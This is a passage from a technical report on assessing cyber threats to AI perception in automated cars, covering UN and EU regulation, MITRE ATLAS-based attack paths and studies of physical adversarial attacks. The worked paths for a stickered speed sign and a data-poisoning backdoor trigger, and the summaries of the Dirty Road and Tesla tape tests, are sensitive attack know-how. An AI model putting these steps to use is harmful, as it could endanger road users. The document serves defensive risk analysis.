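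There is also some doubt about whether threat A, an altered road sign, counts as a cyber threat. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a road sign is neither. But it defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. The attack also exploits a weakness in the car's software. The broader reading therefore seems more plausible, which would make an altered sign at least one of the "other" risks that a carmaker has to consider.

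National authorities have some influence over such questions. The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022), for example, issued its own procedures and criteria for approvals under Regulation 155. Authorities must share their methods with each other, and a UN working party settles disagreements by agreeing on a common interpretation.

#### Poisoned training data

For threat B, the poisoned fleet data, the entries about servers help if the attacker works for the carmaker or breaks into its systems. They don't help much if a contractor's employee labels signs that show 80 as 120. The carmaker's general duty to manage supplier risks covers that case better.

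Secure updates don't solve the problem either. They can confirm that a new model came from the carmaker and wasn't changed on the way, but in threat B the carmaker has trained the poisoned model itself and sends it out in a genuine update.

A carmaker must protect the vehicle against any risk it has identified. If the mitigations in Annex 5 are irrelevant or insufficient, it must find another that works. So a threat scenario that an analyst takes from ATLAS can lead to a legal duty, even though using ATLAS was optional. Because each risk it finds adds work, a carmaker may have a reason not to look very hard. The requirement for an exhaustive assessment counters this incentive, but only if the authority knows enough about machine learning to notice what is missing.

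### The EU's coordinated risk assessment

*Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an assessment dated 30 January, covers AI more fully. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states work together on cybersecurity, carried it out with the European Commission and ENISA. The Commission published it on 13 February, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

National experts identified risks, then assigned each one an impact category and a likelihood category. The group discussed the results at a workshop and afterwards. The group followed an EU method set out in what it describes as an internal document, so outsiders can't fully check how the experts chose the categories.

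The experts identified 107 risks. The group picked out 14 with "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received. Five of these involve automated driving software or sensors:

- RS_49: an attacker moves from another vehicle system into the systems that process data and make driving decisions.
- RS_50: an attacker changes how the automated driving system functions by using adversarial techniques.
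- RS_51: a hostile foreign state changes the system during training, so that it behaves unexpectedly in specific situations abroad.
- RS_35: an attacker uses the sensing systems to get into other vehicle systems.
- RS_36: an attacker uses other vehicle systems to get into the sensing systems.

Threat A belongs under RS_50. The group treats manipulated camera input mainly as a problem for the software that interprets the image, because the error occurs there. Threat B is close to RS_51, but that scenario assumes the attacker is a foreign state, perhaps one pressuring a supplier. A labeller bribed by a criminal would cause similar damage but doesn't fit the description.

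The group cites experiments with stickers on signs, projected images and false lidar signals as evidence for RS_50. It knows of no recorded attack directly targeting a vehicle's onboard AI, but the experts considered such an attack plausible. The group adds that an attack would be hard to prove because the systems are so complex, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

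An analyst can't copy these scores into a TARA. "Critical" isn't one of the four impact ratings in ISO/SAE 21434, and likelihood is different from attack feasibility. The scores also apply to connected and automated vehicles in general, not to one carmaker's design.

#### Is the risk already covered?

The group concludes that the EU's vehicle approval rules address RS_50 if carmakers implement them adequately. The text of Regulation 155 doesn't justify that much confidence. According to the group, the regulation explicitly covers manipulated and spoofed sensor inputs and requires a TARA that includes "manipulation of sensors and perception data". The regulation contains neither that phrase nor the term TARA. The closest wording is in entries 16.3 and 32.1, but the mitigations for those entries wouldn't prevent an attack that uses a sticker.

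Citing ISO 26262, the group also relies on safety fallbacks, such as handing control to the driver when someone has compromised a sensor. In threat A, however, the camera works normally and accurately photographs the altered sign, so a check for faulty or compromised sensors would probably find nothing wrong.

The group is less confident about RS_51, which covers suppliers that a government could coerce. It considers the existing rules inadequate against such suppliers, partly because manufacturers verify the content of their own updates. The group's conclusions label this scenario RS_50, although the description matches RS_51.

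#### The recommendations

Of the 16 recommendations, eight are for the Commission, four for member states, three for manufacturers and one for operators of charging stations. The most prominent ones concern high-risk suppliers. The group wants the Commission and member states to find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on these suppliers, especially for driving software and for control systems that receive remote updates. It also asks member states to consider sharing information about incidents.

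The document, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers consider the identified risks in their risk management, secure their cloud systems better and tell customers more about how they process vehicle data. None of its 16 recommendations calls for tests with altered signs, checks on training labels or the use of an AI attack catalogue.

### How does the EU AI Act treat vehicles?

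The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to cars mainly through vehicle law. As the NIS Cooperation Group explains, the Act amended the EU's General Safety Regulation for motor vehicles. Where an AI system is a safety component, type approval must take into account the AI Act's requirements on data quality, risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

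These requirements match the running example much more closely than Annex 5 does. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, names data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. But taking requirements into account is weaker than having to comply with them directly, and their effect on a carmaker depends on what the vehicle rules eventually contain.

The group gives 2 August 2027 as the date for full implementation of the rules on AI and vehicle approval. In July 2026, after the group wrote this, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, so the date may no longer hold for vehicles.

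Two other EU laws cover parts of the problem. The NIS2 Directive requires cybersecurity measures from companies in critical sectors, including vehicle manufacturing, which could help protect the servers where a carmaker keeps its training images. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products, excludes vehicles that the General Safety Regulation covers but applies to some components sold separately.

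### The UN regulation on automated driving

A newer UN regulation will probably matter too, because the example car has Level 3 automation. The UN's vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They include a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel technical regulation that other countries can use as a non-binding template.

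The first of these, Regulation 185, isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. For now, the EU's rules for Level 3 driving on motorways follow the older UN Regulation 157.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm article on the draft, explains that manufacturers must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also have cybersecurity and software update capabilities. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes the parallel technical regulation's approach to security as consistent with Regulation 155.

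The comparison with a human driver could matter for threat A. A careful person would probably still read 80 on a sign with a small sticker, so a car that reads 120 does worse than the person. A convincing fake sign would fool both the person and the car. A carmaker might therefore find it easier to defend the car's response to the fake sign than to the sticker, even if the car ends up at the same speed.

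The regulation relies more on the safety case, company processes and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This leaves carmakers largely free to choose their evidence. They could draw on ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, or ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI and safety in road vehicles, though neither is law.

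Officials have also been working on guidance about which security problems carmakers should report. An earlier draft referred to a "safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is an electronic control unit in the car). A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace this with any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit. A sticker on a sign doesn't compromise an ECU in the usual sense, so the earlier wording would probably have excluded threat A. The proposed wording might include it, if the authorities accept that fooling an ECU's software is a threat to the ECU.

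## How does a catalogue entry become a threat scenario for a particular vehicle?

No rule specifies how to turn an ATLAS entry into a threat scenario, so carmakers have to choose their own procedure. The one below has seven steps, most of which ISO/SAE 21434 requires. Some of the detail comes from published methods.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. List the assets of the learned function | The standard; counting training data as an asset follows ENISA |
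| 2. Filter entries by asset, life-cycle stage and attacker access | Adapted from published methods |
| 3. Name the lost security property | The standard |
| 4. Write the damage scenario | The standard |
| 5. Write the threat scenario | The standard |
| 6. Chain techniques into an attack path | The standard requires a path; the chaining comes from published methods |
| 7. Record the reasons for rejecting entries | An illustrative addition |

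The worked answers for the example car are also illustrations, not findings from a real TARA.

### Listing the assets

Analysts usually look for assets on a diagram of the item. Abouelnaga and Jakobs derive them from the preliminary architecture and the security assumptions. Their examples are control units, sensors, actuators, applications and communication data, all inside the vehicle. For the example car, the assets would be the camera, the computer that runs the network and the messages to speed control. The training data is on a server outside the vehicle, so it wouldn't be among them.

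Specialists in AI security can also leave out the asset under attack. Dede and colleagues describe an attack on training data, but the assets they list for it are decision-making algorithms and vehicle functions, not the data itself. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, republishes ATLAS entries with a field for the artefacts each attack affects. D3FEND lists none for *Physical Environment Access* or *Poison Training Data* (an older name for Training Data Poisoning).

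The example car has at least four assets connected with its learned function:

- Perception outputs: the speed limit and lane position that the network passes to speed control.
- Model weights: the values that developers adjust during training, with a copy in every car.
- Training images: the pictures of unusual cases that the fleet sends back.
- Labels: what people have recorded about those pictures.

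In threat A, the asset is the speed limit that the network outputs. The road sign isn't an asset, because it's outside the item and belongs to the road authority.

The model's parameters also need protection against theft. Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that attackers can sometimes recover parameters from physical side effects of the computation, such as power consumption. An attacker could do this at home with a spare unit from the parts market.

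To include the images and labels, the analyst has to extend the diagram beyond the car. The standard leaves some room for this. According to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues, the item definition must also specify the operational environment, including the item's interactions during use. Sending images to the carmaker is one of those interactions. From there, the analyst can follow the data to the labelling contractor, into training and back to the car as an update.

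### Filtering the catalogue

The analyst next needs a quick way to discard most of ATLAS. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-based System Architecture*, sort machine-learning vulnerabilities by the security property they compromise and by life-cycle phase, either training or inference (the use of the trained model). Threat A concerns inference, while threat B starts in training and takes effect at inference.

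The analyst can then ask what access each attack needs. Breier and Hou use five attacker profiles:

- the owner of the vehicle
- a workshop
- an unauthorised person with the vehicle for minutes or hours
- an analyst with a spare unit
- a remote attacker who can run code in the car

These profiles were designed for hardware attacks, so each one involves a component or software running on it. The example car needs two more profiles: a person at the roadside who never touches the car, and a person who can influence the training data. With only the original five, the filter would remove the decisive steps of both threats.

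Using the filter still takes expertise. Marchal and colleagues found that security frameworks for machine learning, including those from MITRE and ENISA, require significant knowledge of machine-learning security. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues see a similar gap in existing automotive TARA frameworks, which neglect data-driven decision-making. It would make sense for someone who trains the network to help with this step.

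### Writing the two scenarios

The analyst has to name the asset and the harm to a road user in each threat scenario, so copying the text of an ATLAS entry isn't enough.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a headlamp example from the standard that shows the expected form. The damage scenario is a collision with a narrow object, such as a tree, after the headlamps go off unexpectedly at night. In the threat scenario, someone spoofs a signal, so the lamp request loses its integrity and the headlamps may switch off.

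Both threats in the running example also compromise integrity. Threat A compromises the integrity of the network's output. Threat B compromises that of the training data first, then the weights, and finally the output. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise classifies data poisoning as a loss of integrity.

The analyst could write the scenarios like this:

- Damage scenario for A and B: the car drives at 120 km/h where the limit is 80 km/h and hits slower traffic.
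- Threat scenario A: someone alters a speed-limit sign, so the speed limit sent to speed control loses its integrity and the car may drive too fast.
- Threat scenario B: someone corrupts the training data, so the model weights lose their integrity and cars with the new version may drive too fast past certain signs.

The damage scenario doesn't mention stickers or labels because the crash is just as bad whatever caused the wrong speed limit. Threats A and B can share it, although threat B could cause the same crash in many cars. An attacker might also make the car read a limit that is too low, which could make it brake suddenly on a motorway. That would need its own damage scenario.

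Technique names belong in the attack path, not in the threat scenario. Breier and Hou keep hardware attack methods there, and the same rule works well for ATLAS techniques. If MITRE renames or splits an entry, the analyst only has to change a step in the path.

### Chaining techniques into attack paths

In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) trace each attack path from a valid attack surface to an asset. They criticise methods that list isolated threats, because a list doesn't show how an attacker would get from one of the vehicle's interfaces to an asset. A selection of ATLAS entries has the same problem until the analyst puts the entries in order and adds any missing steps.

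*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques and using ATT&CK for the conventional steps around them, such as misusing someone's login details.

Dede and colleagues provide a starting point for both paths. To alter a sign, their attacker studies the camera and classifier, tests different patterns and then changes the real sign.

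In their more elaborate poisoning attack, the attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Cars stop for it and report an anomaly, and a human operator corrects the model so that cars won't stop for such signs. The attacker repeats this with different vehicles to make the correction more likely to end up in the model. After the next update, the attacker only has to change the T on a real stop sign to an H.

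Motorways don't have stop signs, so the version for threat B uses a round sign with a red border that reads "BO". The network classifies it as an 80 speed limit sign, but a person can see that it isn't. The attack path assumes that cars report a sign as unusual when it disagrees with their digital map.

| Step | What happens | Where | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The attacker rents a car of the same model and watches which speed limit it displays | Another car | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
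| A2 | The attacker tries stickers on a copy of an 80 sign until the display shows 120 | Private land | Craft Adversarial Data; Verify Attack |
| A3 | The attacker puts the sticker on a motorway sign | Roadside | Physical Environment Access |
| A4 | The network in a passing car outputs 120 | Target car | Evade AI Model |
| A5 | Speed control accepts 120 and the car speeds up | Target car | None |
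| B1 | The attacker puts up "BO" signs | Roadside | Physical Environment Access |
| B2 | Fleet cars send pictures of them to the carmaker | Fleet cars and carmaker's servers | Training Data Poisoning |
| B3 | A labeller marks the pictures "not a speed limit" | Carmaker or contractor | Training Data Poisoning |
| B4 | Developers train, test and release a new version of the network | Carmaker | None |
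| B5 | The fleet installs the update | Every car of the model | None |
| B6 | The attacker tapes over part of the 8 on a real 80 sign so that it looks like a B | Roadside | Insert Backdoor Trigger |
| B7 | The network ignores the sign and the car continues at 120 | Target car | Evade AI Model |

In the steps without an ATLAS entry, the carmaker's own staff or software do their normal work. These steps are still part of the path. For example, threat A would fail at step A5 if speed control rejected a sudden jump from 80 to 120.

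#### Threat A needs no access to the vehicle

The attacker in threat A never opens, connects to or approaches the target car. The rented car in step A1 is only for practice. The sticker would work just as well if the carmaker locked every diagnostic port, authenticated every message and signed every update.

Someone who starts from the car's ports and wireless links could therefore miss this attack. Kayashima and colleagues say that analysts of in-vehicle systems need to consider attacks through a component's sensor, so the diagram should show the scene in front of the camera as an input that anyone can change.

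#### Threat B begins in the carmaker's data process

The attacker in threat B doesn't need to break into anything either. The fleet cars report the strange sign as intended, and an honest labeller labels it correctly. MITRE notes that data poisoning doesn't always require changing the labels.

An analysis limited to the vehicle would begin at step B5, when a genuine update arrives. By then, the only step left in the attack is placing a piece of tape. Dede and colleagues think a robust check of the reported anomalies could easily catch the attack, but detecting it in the model afterwards could be difficult. The best place for a defence may be the labelling office, where someone could ask why so many cars have reported the same odd sign.

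The threat scenario has other attack paths. A bribed worker at the labelling service could change the labels directly, as in MITRE's entry on compromised *Data*, without any "BO" signs. An intruder could use a stolen password to get into the server that holds the images, and the analyst would describe those steps using ATT&CK. All these paths lead to the same poisoned weights, so they belong under one threat scenario.

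Lane perception is vulnerable to similar attacks. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) introduces a method that uses an image generator to make natural-looking triggers for poisoned lane-detection models and picks the most effective position for the trigger in each scene. The results show a high success rate and better concealment than earlier methods, so a reviewer who looks only for odd patches in training images might miss the poisoning.

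The analyst will probably need information from the labelling contractor, which could be hard to get. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, report that carmakers and suppliers typically share as little as possible. They recommend an agreement that specifies what each side will share, such as the assumed steps of an attack path. They have component suppliers in mind, but a carmaker could use a similar agreement to find out who checks the labels.

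### Recording rejected entries

Ebrahimi and colleagues want threat modelling to be repeatable, so that different experts arrive at the same list, and traceable, so that each threat can be linked to some part of the system. If the analyst lists only accepted threats, a reader can't tell whether a missing entry was rejected for a good reason or never read. A short record of each rejected entry and the reason for rejecting it solves this, especially if it includes what would cause the analyst to reconsider.

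| Entry | Decision | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned Datasets | Rejected: the network trains on private fleet images | Developers add a public dataset |
| Poison AI Model | Direct changes to the weights get a separate threat scenario | Not applicable |
| Denial of AI Service | Separate threat scenario, because the lost property is availability | Not applicable |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | Rejected: the harm is wasted time and lost confidence | MITRE adds physical harm to the entry |
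| Entries on chatbots and AI agents | Rejected: the function and its data process use neither | The carmaker uses an agent to sort or label images |

Of the rejections, that of *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, which MITRE has since merged into a broader entry, has the weakest grounds. Developers often supplement their own images with public ones, and they may assume that later processing will dilute any poison. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested this with 3D point clouds, the kind of data that lidar produces. They used a generative network to create more training examples from a poisoned dataset. The poison survived, spread to the new examples and disrupted the classifiers' decisions. Camera images could behave differently, but the result is a good reason to reconsider the rejection when developers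 add a public dataset.

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers both training on poisoned data and changing the weights directly, so it overlaps with threat B. Direct changes deserve their own threat scenario because the attacker and the defences are different. In another scenario from Dede and colleagues, an attacker breaks into the carmaker's server and sends the fleet a malicious model as an update. Checking labels wouldn't help against that attack. Breier and Hou similarly treat malicious hardware changes in the supply chain as separate branches of the TARA.

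### Attack patterns linked to STRIDE

Marques and colleagues link a catalogue to a TARA more automatically. They use CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue, which contains more than 500 attack patterns and covers computer systems in general. They store it in a database and use an existing mapping to connect each pattern to one or more STRIDE categories. An analyst classifies a threat under STRIDE, looks up patterns that fit the interface and builds an attack path from the steps listed in a pattern.

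The database also gives each pattern a likelihood, a required skill level and a typical severity. Likelihood and skill level are each rated low, medium or high, which score 1, 3 or 5 points. Their sum gives the feasibility, and the typical severity gives the impact.

They tried the method on two Bluetooth attacks against the standard's example headlamp system. One is a spoofing attack that weakens the encryption so that the attacker can impersonate a trusted device, and the other overloads the Bluetooth software. The spoofing attack received a risk value of 3 with the method, compared with 4 in the standard's example. The overload attack received a 2 in both.

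The difference seems to come from the impact rating, although Marques and colleagues attribute it to their way of calculating feasibility and suggest that their result may be more realistic. CAPEC gives the spoofing attack a severity of "High", its second-highest level, while the standard's example gives the collision the highest rating. With "Very High", their matrix would also have produced a 4. CAPEC's severity describes an attack on a typical system, whereas the standard's rating accounts for the car driving in the dark.

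The skill scoring also appears to be backwards, because an attack that requires more skill receives more points and therefore a higher feasibility. If low skill scored 5 points instead of 1, the overload attack would have 8 points instead of 4 and a risk value of 3, so it would no longer match the standard.

Two attacks on one system are too few to validate the method. But taking attack steps from a database is separate from the scoring and could also work with ATLAS. The study covers neither ATLAS nor learned perception. The headlamp system has a camera that detects oncoming cars, but the asset in the example is the message about those cars, not the detection.

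### DefenseWeaver

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, use language models instead of a fixed catalogue. Their system, DefenseWeaver, works at the function level, which means that it considers details such as the chip and software version in each component. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a model of the system and a threat scenario with one or more entry points and a target.
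2. The program finds every route from an entry point to the target and removes components that aren't on any route.
3. It breaks the routes into small pieces, each with one component and its connections.
4. A language-model agent suggests attack methods for each piece.
5. A second agent joins the pieces into an attack tree, which shows the alternative ways of reaching the target, and asks for changes if they don't fit together.
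6. A third agent rates feasibility and impact and works out the risk value.

The underlying model is GPT-4. Yang and colleagues used expert reports covering 116 threat scenarios to train the agent that suggests attacks. The rating agent looks up similar past cases instead.

DefenseWeaver was used in four projects with carmakers, covering a cockpit computer, a keyless entry system and two body control modules, which operate functions such as door locks. Security testers followed its suggestions on the real components, and the paper reports 11 practical attack paths. The appendix shows that two of these ended when read protection stopped the testers from extracting the firmware, so nine is a fairer count.

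DefenseWeaver generated different attacks for the two body control modules because the cars differed in other details, even though both had the same route from the entertainment system through a gateway to the module. In car A, the gateway ran an old version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, with a known flaw. Car B had a newer version but also an exposed debugging port.

Yang and colleagues also compared its attack trees with those of seven human experts in six scenarios, including a drone and a ship's navigation system. The experts scored the trees from 1 to 4.

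| Measure | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of redundancy | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

The time saving is large, and the difference in fit is notable because experts sometimes added components that didn't exist. The novelty score is harder to interpret, since a new attack may not work. The tests on real components are stronger evidence. DefenseWeaver has also produced more than 8,200 attack trees in commercial use at companies including Xiaomi.

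None of the four vehicle projects involved a perception network. DefenseWeaver also relies on the user to supply the threat scenario and the entry points, so it wouldn't find threats A and B unless the user had already thought of them. The user would have to add the road sign as an entry point for threat A and the labelling process for threat B. The system can handle parts outside the car, as it did with the cloud server that sends updates to the cockpit computer. But users can exclude classes of attack, including social engineering, which could remove the bribed labeller from the analysis.

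### Weaknesses that architecture diagrams don't show

In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 blog post for the self-driving company PlusAI, Ma argues that a TARA made from architecture diagrams misses the most exploitable weaknesses. The diagrams show which components exist and how they communicate, but not that a programmer postponed adding authentication or that a library fails to check the length of incoming data. Ma places these weaknesses two or three levels of detail below the TARA. A TARA that covers everything in the documents can therefore look complete even if the documents leave out the dangerous parts.

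Ma recommends four changes:

- Map everything that is exposed inside the software, as well as the vehicle's external interfaces.
- Give priority to functions that directly affect driving, such as localisation, planning and control.
- Attack the system before finalising the threat model.
- Fit the findings into the compliance process afterwards, so that the process doesn't limit the search.

The post contains no data, and its opening example, in which an attacker sends messages to the driving software through an unprotected connection, is hypothetical. But DefenseWeaver's results offer some support. The testers reverse-engineered the cockpit computer's firmware and found that the software would install an update even if the integrity check failed. An architecture diagram would not show this flaw, since it would presumably contain a box for the check.

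The criticism applies more to common practice than to the standard. Grimm and colleagues note that ISO/SAE 21434 allows a TARA at any point in the life cycle but doesn't specify the level of detail. They propose repeating the analysis at successive levels as the design develops. If a weakness found later isn't on any known attack path, they conclude that the analysts have overlooked a threat and need to update the TARA.

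#### Where a catalogue helps

An analyst who has read about similar attacks could find some of Ma's examples on an architecture diagram, without access to the code. In one, an attacker sends false satellite navigation signals and the car gradually loses track of its position, although every component works as designed. In another, an attacker triggers a safety mechanism to make the car stop.

The same is true of Threat A. Any network that reads signs may be vulnerable to a carefully designed sticker, so an analyst with ATLAS can add the threat before anyone has written the software. Analysts can also use a catalogue to find questions for the developers, such as whether speed control compares the sign with the map and who reviews a label that contradicts the network.

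It can't answer those questions for a particular car. For threat B, the source code wouldn't be enough either, because the attacker planted the behaviour in the network's weights, which nobody can read like a program. The carmaker has to examine the training data and test the finished network.

#### How far does catalogue knowledge transfer?

In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an attack a language model can reconstruct from knowledge about other vehicles. They combined the Automotive Threat Matrix with 12,786 published software vulnerabilities and 140 reports of security events. They chose four known attacks, on a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW, and removed the information about each target before asking eight models to work out the attack. Each model made ten attempts per vehicle, for a total of 320 tests.

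The models' answers were at least partly valid for 95% of the steps for getting into the vehicle, at the start of an attack, and 99% of the steps for affecting what it does, at the end. The figure for executing malicious code was only 15%, because those steps depend on details such as a particular faulty library in the Nissan. Pi and colleagues conclude that models can suggest threat scenarios and rough attack paths, but that an expert still has to check whether an attack is feasible.

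This fits Ma's argument that general knowledge covers the outline of an attack but tends to fail on the implementation. The catalogue itself may deserve less credit, because the average score changed by less than 1.2 points out of 100 when the researchers removed the whole collection. The models probably knew much of the material already, perhaps including the attacks on the four cars. The collection did add a source for each step, which is valuable in a TARA that an authority may inspect.

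The test has other limitations. One of the eight language models tested also graded the answers, and it ranked first. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better on the missing details. None of the four attacks involved fooling a perception network.

For threats A and B, the missing details include how the network reacts to a sticker at different distances and how many "BO" pictures it takes to change the next version. The carmaker can use an attack path to decide which tests to run. For threat A, someone has to print the stickers and drive past them. However, *STAF* (2025) describes turning attack trees into executable tests as still largely manual.

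## Do attacks on a perception model change how the vehicle drives?

Some do. Researchers have fooled the perception software of production cars and made the cars speed up or follow a false lane line. But many attacks that fool a perception model most of the time have no effect on the driving.

Whether the altered speed-limit sign (threat A) changes how the car drives depends on what happens between step A4 of the attack path, where the network outputs 120, and step A5, where the car speeds up.

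### From a wrong output to a wrong speed

Tracking software filters out brief mistakes. It typically starts to follow an object only after the network has detected it in several camera frames in a row, and drops it only after the network has missed it in several frames in a row. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took settings from Baidu's driving system Apollo, which needs four frames to start following an object and six missed frames to drop it, and from a research paper, which waits for 40 missed frames. A sticker that hides a sign in every second frame would never make either tracker drop a sign it was already following.

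*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on AI security in automated driving, cites an estimate that an attack can fool the camera's object detector up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking.

Sensor fusion combines the camera with radar or lidar. If a sticker hides a car from the camera, the other sensors may still detect something solid. Fusion helps much less with speed limit signs, because normally only the camera can read the number. It can also miss hidden objects. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with a 3D-printed traffic cone that neither the camera nor the lidar software detected. Almost every attack it lists on a system with fusion required full knowledge of the model, so fusion probably makes attacks harder.

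A map check suits threat A better. If the map gives a limit of 80 and the network reads 120, speed control could use the lower number. But the car would also ignore a real increase in the limit until someone updated the map, so a carmaker may not want this rule.

Limits in planning and control can also reduce the effect of a perception error. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a lane-centring system that can change the steering angle by only 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one fooled frame produced a command for a very sharp turn, the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h before the next frame arrived. An attack on steering therefore has to keep working for many frames. A single misread speed limit, however, could set the car's speed for several kilometres, because the car may keep to that limit until it reads another one.

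The driver is the last to respond, and Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. At 120 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in that time. The user of the example car would probably take longer, because they don't have to watch the road.

### Early tests with signs and stickers

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports tests of altered speed-limit signs on a production car. The signs consistently fooled the car's commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the system's internals. They described this as the first successful physical attack of its kind on a commercial system. Their claim was about sign recognition and did not cover the car's speed.

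The best-known test comes from *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a blog post by the security company McAfee (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). The researchers put a piece of tape on the 3 of a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, the cameras in a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X read the sign as 85 mph (137 km/h), and the cruise control accelerated the cars towards that speed.

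Fortune (2020) reported that the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely and nobody was hurt. The cameras came from Mobileye, a supplier that Tesla stopped using in 2016. McAfee didn't find the same weakness when it tested Mobileye's latest camera system. Mobileye argued that a person could have misread the sign. If that is right, the tape was closer to a convincing fake sign than to a pattern that fools only a neural network.

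The McAfee test is still close to threat A, since it combines a production car, an altered speed-limit sign and a change in speed. But the cars are now ten years old, and a researcher who expected the attack was ready to brake.

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put white stickers on a road, and the Autopilot system of a production Tesla followed them as if they were a lane line. Sato and colleagues point out that this part of the road had no real lane lines, so Autopilot was working outside its intended conditions. They tried a similar attack on roads with lane lines, using recorded drives and a different lane-centring system. False lines 12 metres long succeeded in 2.5% of cases, and lines 36 metres long succeeded in 54%.

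### The Dirty Road attack

Sato and colleagues then designed an attack for roads with normal markings. The target was OpenPilot, open-source software that adds Level 2 lane centring to production cars. The attack uses a patch that looks like a dirty road repair but makes the network bend the lane lines it detects. It assumes that the attacker knows in detail how the system works, which is possible with open-source software. They tested it in four ways:

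- **Recorded drives:** they added the patch digitally to 80 scenarios from real driving. It pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, on average within about 0.9 seconds.
- **A miniature road:** they printed the road and patch at a scale of 1:12 and placed OpenPilot's real camera in front of them. The system chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the researchers had planned. Without the patch, it chose 0.9 degrees to the right.
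- **A simulator:** the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions.
- **A production car:** they drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at 45 km/h on a quiet road lined with cardboard boxes. It hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten normal runs.

The researchers fed the false lane positions directly into the Camry's software, partly because they couldn't safely or legally put a patch on a public road. They tested every step of the attack, but never all the steps together with a real patch and a moving car.

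In the Camry tests, the other safety features did little to help. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane positions as the steering. The collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. An analyst who relies on a backup feature to stop an attack therefore has to check whether that feature uses the same perception output as the system under attack.

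### Why stop-sign attacks failed in the simulator

Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the work they reviewed measured any effect on the whole driving system. The share was 7% for attacks on camera object detection, the most studied topic, and 100% in comparable research on drones.

They then tested three stop-sign attacks from earlier papers in a driving simulator, at five speeds and in different weather and light. All three were highly effective against the detector. Two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph (16 km/h). The tracker had usually registered the sign before the attack became effective at close range.

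Wang and colleagues made the 2023 test more realistic by using printed signs. They filmed five full-size stop signs with attacks from earlier research beside a real road, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and measured how often research models missed them. They then fed these results into a simulator that included tracking, planning and control. The models missed the signs between 5% and 71% of the time on average, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

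The models made their mistakes at distances where they did not affect braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the model still detected the sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that matter for braking. The simulated car now crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs. The table gives some results for three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors.

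| Model and speed | Model fooled, before and after redesign | Stop line crossed, before and after redesign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71% → 88% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 53% → 70% | 0% → 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53% → 70% | 0% → 100% |
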